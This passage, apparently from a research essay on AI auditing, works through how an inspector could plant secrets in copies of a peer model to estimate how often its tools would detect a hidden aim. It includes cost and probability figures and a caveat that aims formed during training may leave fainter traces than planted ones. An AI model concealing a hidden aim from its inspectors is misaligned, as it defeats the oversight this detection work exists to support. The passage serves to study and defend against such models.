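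An inspector can measure some of this by planting secrets in copies of the peer and counting how many its tools find. Fine-tuning 100 copies on 100 million tokens each would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a cost ratio of about 0.0001. Suppose the inspector starts by giving a 10 per cent chance that the peer has a hidden aim. If its tools find 21 per cent of planted secrets and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 8 per cent. If they find 95 per cent, it falls to about half a per cent. These figures assume that a real hidden aim is as easy to find as a planted secret, but an aim that developed throughout training may leave much less distinct traces than one added by brief fine-tuning.
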